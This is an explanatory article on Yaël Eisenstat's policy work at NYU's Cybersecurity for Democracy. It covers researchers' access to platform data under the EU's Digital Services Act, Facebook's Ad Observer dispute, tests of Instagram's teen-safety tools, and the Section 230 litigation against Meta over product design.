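# Yaël Eisenstat at NYU's Cybersecurity for Democracy: policy work on platforms, AI and elections

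## Eisenstat's role at Cybersecurity for Democracy

Yaël Eisenstat is an American technology policy specialist and former CIA officer. In January 2024 she joined Cybersecurity for Democracy (C4D), a joint research group of New York University and Northeastern University. She did policy work there and then at NYU's Cybersafety Research Center until 2026, when she became chief executive of NGO-ISAC, a network that helps American nonprofits defend themselves against hackers. Throughout her NYU work, she argued that outsiders must be able to study online platforms, that companies should answer for how they design their products, and that platforms should act to lower the risk of political violence and AI-made deception around elections.

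In this field, a platform is an online service, such as Facebook, TikTok or YouTube, that hosts users' posts and decides how to show them. It makes most of those decisions with a recommender system, which is software (usually machine-learned) that chooses and orders what each user sees. In outline, the system collects posts it could show, predicts from past behaviour how likely the user is to click on, watch, share or comment on each one, and puts the highest-scoring posts first. This is called ranking by engagement. Angry posts can rise without any engineer favouring them if users react to them more. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video. Someone might use it to make a fake recording of a candidate, and a recommender system would then determine how many voters come across it.

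### Before 2024

Eisenstat spent 14 years in public service as an intelligence officer, a diplomat and a White House adviser, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *About* page. She worked on counterterrorism at the CIA, served at the US embassy in Nairobi from 2004 to 2006, and later advised Vice President Joe Biden on national security. In June 2018 Facebook hired her to run election integrity operations for political advertising. She left within six months, having realised that she would not change the company from within, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Yael Eisenstat* profile. From autumn 2022 until she joined C4D, she headed the Center for Technology and Society at the Anti-Defamation League, a civil rights organisation founded to fight antisemitism, where she pressed platforms over hate and extremism.

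Eisenstat's time at Facebook convinced her that companies will not correct themselves without outside pressure, and she has said so more firmly over time. Eisenstat, Hendrix and Kreiss (2024), in *Preventing Tech-Fueled Political Violence*, wrote that relying on platforms to do the right thing without regulatory and business incentives "may seem increasingly futile". Eisenstat and Hendrix (2026), in *What Online Platforms Can and Must Do to Help Mitigate Escalating Political Violence*, said outright that they did not expect platforms to do so.

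Both texts are full of advice to companies that Eisenstat does not expect to act, which is slightly odd. She and Hendrix answer that they are building a public record, so that after an attack no executive can claim that nobody saw it coming. In 2024, NYU Tandon's *How social media can avoid fueling another Jan. 6* quoted her making a similar complaint, that companies "continue to act surprised" by major events. On this view, the advice is really meant for the legislators, judges and journalists who can put pressure on the companies.

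Eisenstat's six months at one company are limited evidence for a claim about a whole industry. Arturo Béjar, who now works with C4D, spent longer at Facebook. He led its work on site integrity, security and safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant from 2019 to 2021. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), in *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens*, Béjar said that the company tends to announce safety features when press coverage turns bad, and that he had sat on teams that looked at a problem for a couple of weeks before the company moved on. His account supports Eisenstat's claim, but he is a second critic of the same firm, and extending the claim to TikTok or YouTube is an inference. Béjar also gave a counterexample. He said Google has built protections into its search engine that make suicide content very hard to find, so companies do sometimes build safeguards that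 work, whatever their reasons.

### Platforms as systems with flaws

Two computer scientists lead C4D: Damon McCoy, a professor at NYU's engineering school, and Laura Edelson, now an assistant professor at Northeastern. They began with a project on online political advertising and built tools that let journalists and other researchers see who was behind the ads and which audiences the ads targeted. In early 2021, when Edelson was still McCoy's doctoral student, they widened the project and gave it its present name. The NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Political Ad Initiative Broadens its Focus, Changes its Name* lists conspiracy theories, extremist content, and misinformation about Covid-19 and vaccines as the new subjects.

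One of the first studies under the new name looked at how Facebook users engaged with news around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Most of the increase in engagement was with sources at the partisan extremes and known providers of misinformation, whereas Edelson had expected a general spike like the one on election day. In August 2021, Facebook suspended the team members' accounts in a dispute over Ad Observer, the group's tool for collecting political ads.

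The word "cybersecurity" in the group's name refers to its method. According to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe's *Cybersecurity for Democracy* entry, the group uses traditional security techniques to find the weaknesses in platforms that people exploit to mislead others, and then develops ways to reduce them. A security researcher studying software looks for the weakness that allows an attack, shows that it works, and proposes a repair, without spending much time on the attackers' character. If the same approach carries over to platforms, a false advertisement about voting machines is interesting mainly for what it reveals about the advertising system that accepted it.

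On 28 August, Cybersecurity for Democracy (C4D) ran a small test of Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. The group searched Meta's public ad library for ads that linked to Telegram, a messaging service, and reviewed the most recent American ones by hand. It reports that 64% appeared to break Meta's own rules, some by promoting illegal activity. As a small fix, the group proposed flagging every ad with a Telegram link for human review before it runs. The test shows how easy the violations are to find, but a one-day sample of one kind of ad can't show how common they are across Meta's advertising.

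The larger example is a 2025 report on Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. According to Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group that took part, Béjar tested the tools on trial accounts that March, and C4D checked the results with him in June and July. The tests covered 47 of the 53 tools that Meta listed. They used red teaming, in which testers act as an attacker or a careless user and try to get around a protection.

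For each tool they asked, among other things, whether it was meant to prevent harm or to limit it afterwards, and whether it was on by default or teenagers had to find, enable and configure it themselves. They sorted the risks into six kinds: harmful content, unwanted contact, bad conduct, commercial exploitation, compulsive use, and the spread of a user's material beyond its intended audience. In one test, Béjar sent a comment that combined a sexual insult with an incitement to suicide, and none of the filters for aggressive messages reacted. In another, Instagram's search autocomplete suggested phrases about being thin, which led directly to the eating disorder material that the search protections were supposed to block.

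Hendrix reports that the testers rated 64% of the tools red, meaning ineffective or no longer available. Nine tools reduced harm with limitations, and eight worked as Meta had advertised. The great merit of these results is that anyone with a test account can try to repeat them. The checking was less independent than it sounds, though, since Béjar took part and C4D lists him among its staff. He also told Hendrix that he had brought in campaigning organisations because he thinks only regulation will improve matters. The failed tests are evidence about the tools, but the number of teenagers harmed as a result has yet to be measured.

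The security analogy is strongest when a company has said what its product should do, because a software flaw is a departure from intended behavior. In both tests, Meta had set that standard itself, in its advertising rules and its promises to parents. Edelson therefore treats the Instagram findings as a matter of consumer protection. The researchers checked whether Meta had described its product truthfully, and they did not need to decide which posts a platform ought to allow.

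A recommender system that promotes inflammatory posts is a harder case. It may be doing what its designers built it to do, in which case calling that a "flaw" means applying a standard from outside the company. The evidence is also more open to argument. Cybersecurity for Democracy states as settled that engagement-based recommendation algorithms "thrive on polarizing and extreme content". Eisenstat and Hendrix write more carefully that social media is not the sole cause of polarisation, and that research points to a "troubling relationship" between the design of platforms and the depth of American divisions.

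C4D's subjects have shifted since 2021. Edelson told Hendrix in October 2025 that the lab works mainly on harm to users on large platforms and ways to get around censorship technology. The group takes no money from platforms such as Facebook or Google. It names Democracy Fund and Media Democracy Fund as funders, and both have public aims of their own in this area. The group says it tries to publish most of its data and code so that others can check the work.

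### Eisenstat's posts, with dates

On 2 January 2024, Edelson announced Eisenstat's appointment as Senior Policy Fellow, a title that later biographies usually shorten to Senior Fellow. Her role covered democratic discourse on the major platforms, AI-powered political messaging, and the open sharing of information ahead of that year's presidential election.

She later became Director of Policy and Impact, though there is no firm date for the change. C4D's staff page lists her under that title. By June 2026, her articles listed her with the same title at the Cybersafety Research Center, which NYU Tandon's *What Online Platforms Can and Must Do to Help Mitigate Escalating Political Violence* notice describes as part of the NYU Center for Cybersecurity. C4D is also based at the Center for Cybersecurity.

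The Cybersafety Research Center is probably C4D under a new name, since the job and the parent body are the same. However, Edelson was still introducing herself as co-director of C4D in October 2025, and the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Disinformation and Deepfakes* page, which mentions a conference held on 30 March 2026, still lists C4D as an affiliated project, though the page may be out of date. C4D also belongs to two universities, whereas NYU describes the newer centre only as part of NYU. Neither NYU nor C4D explains the relation in these descriptions, so the newer centre could instead be a successor to C4D or a separate body with some of the same people.

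Her departure date is also uncertain, though within a narrower range. *Nine Things Platforms Could Do Now to Help Blunt Political Violence* (Hendrix, 2026) still gave her the NYU title on 28 June 2026. NGO-ISAC introduces her as its chief executive "starting November 4". Her website lists the NYU post as her most recent one before that, without an end date. She most likely left between 28 June and 4 November.

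Eisenstat's new job is a different kind of work, at an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) through which nonprofits warn each other about attacks. Banks and hospitals had such centres before nonprofits did. Security staff from several nonprofits founded NGO-ISAC in 2016, and it now has more than 500 member organisations, according to its *No one should have to defend civil society alone*. In October 2024 it joined Microsoft in a civil action against Star Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russia's security service that had spent nearly two years trying to trick staff at more than 30 civil society organisations with tailored emails. Microsoft seized 66 of the group's web domains and the US Department of Justice took 41 more. Unlike Cybersecurity for Democracy, NGO-ISAC accepts money from platforms. Its sponsors include Google and Microsoft, and its work depends on technology companies'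 help.

### What she signed and what the group issued

Eisenstat co-wrote two reports on political violence and elections. She wrote the first, in 2024, with Justin Hendrix, who edits the nonprofit outlet Tech Policy Press, and Daniel Kreiss, a communication scholar at the University of North Carolina. It grew out of a meeting of experts on 26 March 2024. She and Hendrix wrote the second, in June 2026, with ten named contributors, including former technology company staff, academics and Stephen Richer, a former election official from Maricopa County, Arizona. It includes the specific recommendations that the working group agreed on.

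Agreement of this kind is expert judgement, and it carries more weight the more the experts differed beforehand. The circle was fairly small. Kreiss, who signed the first report, contributed to the second, as did Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, who had published an article with Eisenstat on outdated internet law in January 2024. Richer's participation gives the agreement more weight, because he had run elections and was not one of the usual platform critics.

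The rest of her signed work is journalism and commentary. She has written for Tech Policy Press, Just Security, The Bulwark and The Contrarian, mostly about Meta and the platforms' role in political violence, and has given interviews to CBS News, MSNBC and other outlets.

C4D issued several other documents as its own and did not name Eisenstat when presenting them. One is a brief to an American court, written with legal and social media experts, on whether Section 230 protects Meta's design choices. That law shields online services from liability for their users' posts. Another is C4D's response to a European Commission consultation on researchers' access to platform data. The rest are technical studies of TikTok's data interface for researchers and of how Google and Meta encourage websites to collect visitors' personal information. Eisenstat may well have worked on the brief and the consultation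 response, since policy was her job, but on this evidence they are the group's positions, not her own statements.

Some items are connected both to the group and to Eisenstat individually. C4D published its test of Telegram-linked ads under the group's name, and Eisenstat lists a Marketplace Tech podcast episode about it among her own appearances.

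## Researchers' access to platform data

Researcher data access is how people outside a company obtain data to study its platform. The company may let researchers' software request data through an API (an interface between programs), or give them access to a secure system where it keeps control of the data. Some researchers collect data without the company's help by automatically copying public pages (scraping) or asking users to donate a record of what they see.

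Transparency reports differ from data access because the company writes them about itself and decides what to count. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, requires the largest platforms to publish yearly assessments of the risks they create, along with outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these documents lengthy, legalistic and often hard to understand. They may also assess risks inadequately: the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults Meta for not properly assessing how likely and how severe scam advertising was on Facebook and Instagram, a risk that stayed largely unchanged through four yearly reports. Meta can still contest this finding. A researcher with access to the underlying data could have counted the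 scam ads independently.

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal claim to platform data. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the regime covers platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population visits each month, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. Article 40(12) covers public data, such as posts and their likes, while Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as what individual users saw. Only "vetted" researchers at research organisations can apply for non-public data, and they must study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. In late 2024, C4D submitted advice to the Commission, which was drafting a delegated act with detailed rules for these applications.

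### The case for access

C4D makes three claims in support of researchers' access to platform data: without data, nobody can judge the harm a platform does to a whole society; companies should not choose who studies them; and the data companies supply may be wrong. In a 2024 report, Eisenstat, Hendrix and Kreiss also told companies to "maximize data access", but the detailed argument comes from C4D.

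C4D's review of ads linking to Telegram shows how much outsiders can learn from public data alone. *Don't click this link* (McCoy, Edelson and Eisenstat, 2024) reports that 32 of the 50 ads reviewed in a one-day test, or 64%, appeared to break Meta's rules. Seven more probably did, but the reviewers would have had to visit the linked sites to be certain. Of these 39 ads, nine were for drugs, and most of the others promoted gambling or financial scams. Meta had already removed two of the 50. The reviewers took the idea of flagging Telegram links from early spam filters, which judged an email by its sender's reputation rather than its content.

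In a Marketplace Tech podcast interview about the review, covered in Marketplace's *Telegram-linked ads on Meta platforms may promote illegal activity, report finds* (2024), Eisenstat said that the group had not notified Meta directly, that she had found the same kinds of ads two weeks later, and that Meta's inaction looked like "willful negligence". Neither the write-up nor the interview includes a reply from Meta. The charge is hard to sustain on this evidence, because the people responsible for ads may not have read the published findings. Her stronger complaint was that the ad library had no information on how advertisers had targeted these ads. Measuring the harm would require data that Meta keeps, and without it she could not tell whether children had seen the ads.

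C4D could test Meta because Meta runs a searchable ad library, and the reviewers credited the company for that. Platforms without such a library avoid the criticism these tests can produce, which gives companies an incentive not to offer one and is a reason to make disclosure compulsory.

Better data would still leave some questions open. In *Getting to know the TikTok Research API*, Edelson describes collecting 282,433 American posts about the war in Israel and Gaza from a dozen short periods between October 2023 and January 2024. TikTok's API reported each post's view count, a figure platforms have rarely shared. General posts, mostly news, averaged 4,833 views, compared with 1,584 for pro-Israel posts and 1,386 for pro-Palestinian ones. Edelson noted that the early pattern did not fit the usual story that social media boosts the most extreme voices. Partisan posts drew more likes, comments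 and shares per view for most of the period, so engagement does not seem to explain the gap.

Her categories were rough, since about a third of the general posts in a checked sample were mislabelled. More importantly, the data could show that TikTok's system gave some posts more views, but not why. Researchers need data access to judge the scale of such a pattern, but to find its cause they need to examine the system or see the results of the company's own experiments.

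### Ad Observer and the question of who decides

The group's main evidence against letting companies choose which researchers get data is its own dispute with Facebook over Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the political ads its users saw and Facebook's explanations of why they saw them. More than 16,000 volunteers contributed. According to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Our recommendations to the European Commission on rules for researcher access*, the tool found political ads from foreign government sources in American elections that were missing from Facebook's own archive of political ads.

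Clark, a Facebook product director, gave the company's side in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (2021). He wrote that Facebook had warned the researchers in summer 2020 and sent a formal letter that October, giving them 45 days to comply. He accused them of evading its detection systems and collecting data about users who had never installed the extension. Facebook had also offered them a data set on ad targeting in the 2020 election, which Clark called more comprehensive, but they had declined it.

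The privacy charge looks weak. McCoy replied, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, NYU, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook’s Effort to Squelch Independent Research*, that the "users" were advertisers who had agreed to make their ads public. In an August 2021 letter to Facebook, a few US senators cited independent researchers who had confirmed that the extension collected nothing beyond the frame of the ad. The alternative data set would presumably have come from Facebook's records, which Ad Observer had shown to have gaps.

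Facebook had also cited its privacy obligations under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. Rappler reported that a Facebook spokesman had already conceded that the settlement was not itself the reason for disabling the accounts. He said the settlement required Facebook to have a privacy programme, and that the researchers had broken the programme's rules.

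Facebook's remedy also did not fit its complaint very well. The Markup pointed out that Facebook left the extension running but closed the researchers' personal accounts, which cut them off from its official research tools. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists lost data they had received through the project. Facebook closed the accounts hours after Edelson told the company that she and McCoy were studying disinformation about the Capitol attack. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't prove a motive because the dispute was already a year old.

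A company can also control research without shutting researchers out. In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) describe a model called "independence by permission", in which outside researchers state hypotheses and the platform tests them. Several platforms told Pierri and colleagues that they preferred such alternatives to sharing data directly. Meta worked with about two dozen prominent academics on studies of the 2020 election. A later independent analysis found that the research made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, because it did not disclose temporary changes to the algorithm.

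Someone still has to decide who receives sensitive data. These cases support taking that decision away from the company, and C4D wants public regulators to make it.

### When the supplied data are wrong

The claim that platforms may supply faulty data has the best evidence. C4D's researchers used TikTok's API for a year and a half and published free software to help others use it. Coelho, Barthelemess and Geissler (2024) reported in *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers* that every hashtag search they tried for dates between March 2021 and July 2022 returned a server error. Searches for October 2023 sometimes failed as well. The gaps overlapped with two events the group wanted to study, the overturning of Roe v. Wade and the start of the Israel-Hamas war. Failed requests still counted against the daily limit of 1,000 requests, each for up to 100 videos. TikTok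 had not answered their bug reports of 21 October by the time they published in mid-November.

Edelson had also found a fault that produced no error message. The API often gave much lower view counts than the app did, even for posts that were months old. TikTok blamed an archiving delay of up to ten days, which can't explain the discrepancy in posts that old. Tech Policy Press' *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA* described data quality problems during the 2024 European elections that lasted until TikTok repaired the API in July. AI Forensics' *TikTok’s Research API* (2025) found that data were missing for a notable portion of videos, including advertisements. None of this shows that TikTok distorted its data on purpose, but even unintentional errors could lead researchers to publish wrong results.

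### What C4D asked for

C4D's submission recommended three ways to give researchers access to data. Research APIs suit large studies of what spreads. C4D's 2021 study of news engagement on Facebook depended on CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for tracking public posts, and its work on hate speech against election workers depended on Twitter's API. Public dashboards let people who can't program, including many social scientists, follow the same material. Researcher accounts are ordinary user accounts that researchers create for a study, sometimes using software to repeat set actions. Unlike an API, they can show how a platform treats a particular kind of user, as they did in tests of Instagram's teen protections.

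Two of those sources have since gone. Twitter withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Cybersecurity for Democracy argued that the long life of such tools proves companies can afford to run them. That is a fair point, but sharing data has since become riskier for companies because rivals can train AI models on it.

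C4D then named four categories of data:

- **Posts**, with counts of views and reactions, and the share of views that came from paid promotion and from recommendations. Two posts with a million views each look alike until one learns that an advertiser bought most of the views for one of them.
- **Algorithms and models**, including the recommender system and the software that classifies posts and users.
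- **Source code**, especially for training models. It shows what goal the engineers set, such as longer viewing time, and what they traded away for it.
- **Design documents**, in which staff explain in ordinary language how a system works. Company patents can fill in a little of this from outside, but they describe ideas that the company may never have used.

The last part of the submission proposed ways to check the data that platforms supply. C4D wanted platforms to attend sessions where researchers could ask what a data set included and left out, and to publish summary totals that would help show whether the data was complete. It also wanted researcher accounts as a second source, so that someone could compare the supplied data with what a user sees. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) have since used a similar comparison to audit TikTok's and Meta's research interfaces.

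In an invented example, a platform publishes totals for political posts in one country in May, and a researcher compares them with the file she received.

| | Posts | Views | Views per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public totals | 50,000 | 10,000,000 | 200 |
| Researcher's file | 42,000 | 7,000,000 | 167 |
| Missing | 8,000 | 3,000,000 | 375 |

The file lacks 16% of the posts but 30% of the views, so the missing posts were, on average, more popular than the rest, and any conclusion about what most people saw would be unreliable. Comparing the file with the platform's totals doesn't show which posts are missing. The comparison also fails if the platform calculates its totals from the same incomplete database, because the two would then agree. C4D says researchers have caught major errors this way, and it asked for a rule requiring platforms to replace data that an audit finds faulty.

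### The industry's objections

CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer, communications and internet firms, set out the companies' worries during the same consultation in *Digital Services Act (DSA) Implementation* (2024). It warned that people with bad intentions might pose as researchers or that hackers might target honest ones, and it wanted clear legal consequences for mishandling data. It also wanted every applicant to belong to an EU-based organisation, which would probably have excluded C4D.

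Misuse of platform data is a serious concern, and companies are not the only ones raising it. *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) points out that universities anywhere in the world can apply for access, including ones under political pressure from their governments. Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, has replied to the companies that they regularly sell such data themselves (reported in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). Her reply is effective in debate, but it doesn't show that a university can keep the data safe.

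On trade secrets, CCIA Europe argued that researchers might learn how a platform detects criminals, and that publishing this would help the criminals. C4D's answer lacks detail. It accepted that different data need different protection, but asked for models and training code without proposing how to keep them confidential.

The association also wanted platforms to see each full application, including the applicant's funding, and to comment on it. C4D opposed any arrangement that gave platforms a veto, and its experience with Facebook explains why. A right to comment is not a veto, and a platform may know of a conflict of interest that a regulator has missed, but a company with a large legal department could use every comment to cause delay. C4D made the same argument about delay against another industry proposal, to decide the form of access case by case. It preferred a standard list of access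 types that regulators would update on a schedule, as technical standards bodies do.

### The rules of 2025 and how they have worked

The European Commission adopted the delegated act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, in July 2025. It gives researchers access to much of the data C4D had asked for but includes hardly any of the checks C4D had requested.

| C4D's request | The delegated act |
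|---|---|
| A standard list of access types | The regulator chooses the method case by case |
| Posts, with the sources of their views | Examples include recommendation data and what individual users saw |
| Models, training code, design documents | Examples include data on moderation systems and tests of new features, but not training code |
| Question sessions with the platform | Platforms must supply codebooks, change logs and technical documentation |
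| Researcher accounts as a check | No provision |
| Public summary totals | Public catalogues describe the available data, without totals |
| Replacement of faulty data | No provision |

The examples are not exhaustive, so a researcher could still ask for training code. Tests of new features may be the most valuable item, because a company that shows two versions of a feed to different users learns what the change caused. Edelson's TikTok data could not show this. But Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, notes that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and that platforms read the word narrowly, as predefined sets of aggregated and anonymised numbers.

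The companies also won some points. Regulators have 80 working days to decide on an application; according to CCIA Europe, the draft had allowed five. Platforms have three working days to report that they have opened access, the minimum the association had requested. The companies did not get a formal role in vetting, and commercial interests are not automatic grounds for refusal. Regulators can instead require researchers to work in a secure environment, which addresses much of the trade-secret objection.

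Researchers apply to the national regulator of the country where the platform is established, which for most large platforms is Ireland. They can apply directly or through the regulator in their own country. If the platform's regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request, and the platform has 15 days to seek changes. The regulator then has 15 days to rule on them, and mediation can add 40 working days. Van de Kerkhof puts the total at up to 150 working days before any extra delay, long enough for a researcher's funding to run out.

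The rules came into force in late October 2025, and Pierri and colleagues expected the first decisions in February 2026. But in mid-September 2026, according to Bruns, Weller told a conference in Hamburg that regulators had yet to approve a single application for non-public data. She described several rounds of questions before an application came up for approval, and called the platforms' data catalogues highly superficial. Some of the delay may be because the procedure is new. Nobody had yet been able to test whether the data that researchers receive under these rules are any good.

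Public data are easier to get, but *In Critical Condition* (Scott and Seiling, 2025) found that platforms still vet applicants themselves, using their own forms. X's form had 11 required fields and Meta's had 53 questions. Most applicants waited a month or two for an answer, and some waited more than 200 days. TikTok accepted only researchers from Britain, the United States and the European Economic Area, although the DSA sets no such limit. X, YouTube, Meta and TikTok all prohibited scraping in their terms of service, which removes an obvious way to check the data they supply.

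Meta required applicants to some of its research programmes to verify their Facebook accounts. When C4D wrote to the Commission, its members could not do so because they still had no accounts.

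## Responsibility for product design and the limits of Section 230

Even if a platform's data show that one of its features harms people, an American court can refuse to hold the company liable. The main obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Meta. Eisenstat argues that this protection covers what users say, and that a company should still be responsible for how it builds its product.

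### The moderator's dilemma

Congress wrote Section 230 after two defamation cases. American law had long distinguished publishers, such as newspapers, from distributors, such as newsstands and libraries. A publisher is liable for everything it prints because it controls the content, while a distributor, which can't check everything it carries, is liable only for material that it knew, or had reason to know, was unlawful. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, an early online service, as a distributor because it exercised little or no control over what it carried. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, exposing it to greater liability because it had content rules and removed some offensive posts from its bulletin boards.

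The two rulings created the moderator's dilemma. A service that moderated at all risked liability for every unlawful post it missed. To avoid this, it could delete anything that looked risky, stop moderating, or stop hosting users' posts. Section 230 removed that threat, and people have argued since then about how much else it protects.

### The 2025 brief

In October 2023 a large group of states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to make children use them compulsively and had misled the public about the danger. Gonzalez Rogers's court order, *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2024), lists 33 states in one joint complaint and Florida in a separate one. By June 2026, 29 states remained in the joint case, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re* (2026). Some news reports give 29 as the original number.

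In her 2024 order, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the suits go ahead but held that Section 230 protected most of the features the states had challenged. Both sides appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. On 30 June 2025, C4D filed a friend-of-the-court brief there in support of the states, together with the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, the Tech Justice Law Project and eleven legal scholars.

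Eisenstat did not sign EPIC's *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), but she co-wrote C4D's defence of it, so its main argument is hers as well as the group's. Eisenstat and Murray (2025) explain in *C4D partners with legal and social media experts on amicus brief* that C4D supplied the technical analysis of how each feature works, what it is for, and how Meta could build it differently without affecting users' posts.

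Under the test the brief proposes, Section 230 blocks a claim only if the company could meet its alleged duty solely by monitoring, editing or removing users' posts, and only if that duty arises simply because the company hosts or moderates posts. Two earlier Ninth Circuit cases illustrate the test. In *Barnes v. Yahoo*, a woman wanted Yahoo to take down indecent profiles that her former boyfriend had posted. Section 230 blocked her claim that Yahoo had moderated negligently, but she could sue over Yahoo's promise to remove the profiles, because the promise created a separate duty. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, the court allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that encouraged young people to film themselves driving too fast. Snap could have withdrawn the filter without editing or removing anyone's posts.

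### Notifications, from patent to replacement

C4D read company patents for evidence of the behaviour that each feature is meant to produce. For example, Meta's patent on notifications, filed in 2010, describes a system that works out when a user is most likely to respond, based on where she is, what she has clicked on before and how often she reacts to alerts. The system then ranks possible alerts, spaces them out, and holds some back if she begins to ignore them. Each click brings her back to the platform, where Meta can show her more advertising.

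Instead, EPIC and its partners suggest sending alerts less often, in batches, or only at certain times of day. TikTok already sends minors no notifications from 9 or 10 p.m., depending on their age, until 8 a.m. A teenager on such a schedule would still be able to see the same posts in the morning.

Internal documents that emerged in the lawsuit are better evidence than the patents the brief describes. A patent from 2010 can't show how Instagram's alerts worked in 2023, and the patent the brief describes for disappearing posts belongs to Snap. In one internal document, a Meta employee wrote that "our product exploits weaknesses in the human psychology" to increase engagement.

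Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless held that Section 230 protects notifications when they tell users about other people's posts. In a separate case, the Massachusetts high court thought Meta appeared to be the author of its notifications. The Massachusetts court's view seems better for an alert such as "someone liked your photo", since Meta chooses the words and the timing. It is less convincing for an alert that reproduces a friend's message.

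### Business goals and message boards

Eisenstat and Murray argue that courts misunderstand modern recommender systems. A message board gave users material related to what they were looking for, but a modern feed, they write, is designed to produce behaviour that serves the company's business goals, such as more screen time or engagement.

The evidence for the commercial motive is good. Substantially all of Meta's revenue in 2024 came from advertising, and its chief financial officer testified that this revenue was tied to maintaining or increasing users and engagement. However, Eisenstat and Murray overstate the technical point when they say that such systems are "often not based on user signals". By the brief's own account, Meta's systems use users' behaviour to make predictions, although the company chooses the goal.

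A company that wants to keep its users for decades also has some commercial reason to limit compulsive use. A 2023 Instagram presentation described problematic use as a reason people leave, and reported that teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times more likely to delete the app. Nor does a business goal by itself mean that a company isn't publishing, since newspaper editors are still publishing when they choose front pages that sell papers.

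The complaint about message boards is stronger. Gonzalez Rogers called a message board the most basic example of what Section 230 protects and cited *Dyroff*, a 2019 case about a man who died after buying heroin from someone he had met on one. She then relied on *Dyroff* to protect Meta's algorithms. But she also cited two cases about Facebook's own recommendations, so outdated technology can't fully explain her ruling.

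### Ranking a feed

Design is hardest to separate from publishing when a platform ranks a feed. Instagram's main feed gives most weight to five predictions: whether the user will spend a few seconds on a post, comment on it, like it, share it, or tap on the poster's profile photo. EPIC and its partners would have Meta rank posts by relevance or by what users say they want. They point out that this would not require Meta to filter out any posts.

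A hypothetical user will look at only one more post before she puts her phone down. The system predicts a 5% chance that she will comment on her sister's holiday photo and a 20% chance that she will join an argument between strangers. She sees the argument if the system ranks by predicted comments, but the photo if it ranks by her stated wish to see family. Switching to the second ranking is accurately described as both a design change and an editorial decision. It is a design change on the brief's test because nobody at Meta has read, edited or deleted either post. But it also means she no longer sees the argument, and Gonzalez Rogers held that deciding "whether, when, and to whom" to publish is a traditional job of editors, even when an algorithm does it.

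The purpose of Section 230 supports the brief here, because a different ranking goal would not push Meta to censor posts or give up moderation. But a jury that decided which ranking goals were acceptable would influence what millions of people read, which is much closer to editing than a rule about night-time alerts is. EPIC and its partners partly concede this difficulty. They say that claims about some of a recommender system's many components might conflict with Section 230, so courts should examine each component separately.

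Meta argues that deciding how, when, for how long and to whom to show information is what publishers do. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, and NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, take the same view in briefs filed in the Massachusetts case. They add that arranging content is speech protected by the First Amendment, an objection that would still apply if Congress repealed Section 230. The US Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), when it treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content rules as expression. But it did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave. Instagram predicts behaviour and also has guidelines on what it recommends, so *Moody* doesn't settle whether the First Amendment protects its recommendations.

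The design argument is much weaker when the harm comes from the content of posts. Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit alleging that anti-Rohingya content on Facebook had incited violence against the plaintiffs and their villages in Myanmar. Section 230 barred the claims because other people had supplied the content. The argument Eisenstat supports may therefore help a child who can't stop scrolling, but it is much less useful to victims of political violence, her other main concern.

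### The Massachusetts ruling

Massachusetts had brought its own case against Meta in state court, and in November 2025 C4D joined EPIC's second *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) there. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, ruled against Meta on 10 April 2026 in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Drawing on the older law of defamation, the court concluded that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it blames the company both for spreading information and for what that information contained. The state blamed Meta for features that keep children on Instagram whatever the posts contain, so Section 230 did not apply.

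Meta replied that its features could not addict anyone without posts. This argument has some merit, since an endless feed of dull content would hold few teenagers' attention. The court answered that even if a feature needs content to work, the content is not necessarily the source of the harm.

One way to test whether a feature does harm of its own is to change it while keeping the posts the same. According to the states' federal complaint, Meta did this in 2020 in an experiment called Project Daisy. One version hid the like counts on everyone else's posts, and another hid them except on posts from accounts with large followings. Users compared themselves unfavourably with others less often when the counts were hidden, and Meta's researchers recommended hiding them across Instagram. The states allege that Meta dropped the plan after projecting a loss of revenue. Meta said publicly that the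 change was "beneficial for some, and annoying to others" and had less effect than it had hoped. If the states describe the experiment correctly, it shows that a feature can do some harm of its own, though the harm it measured was social comparison, not addiction.

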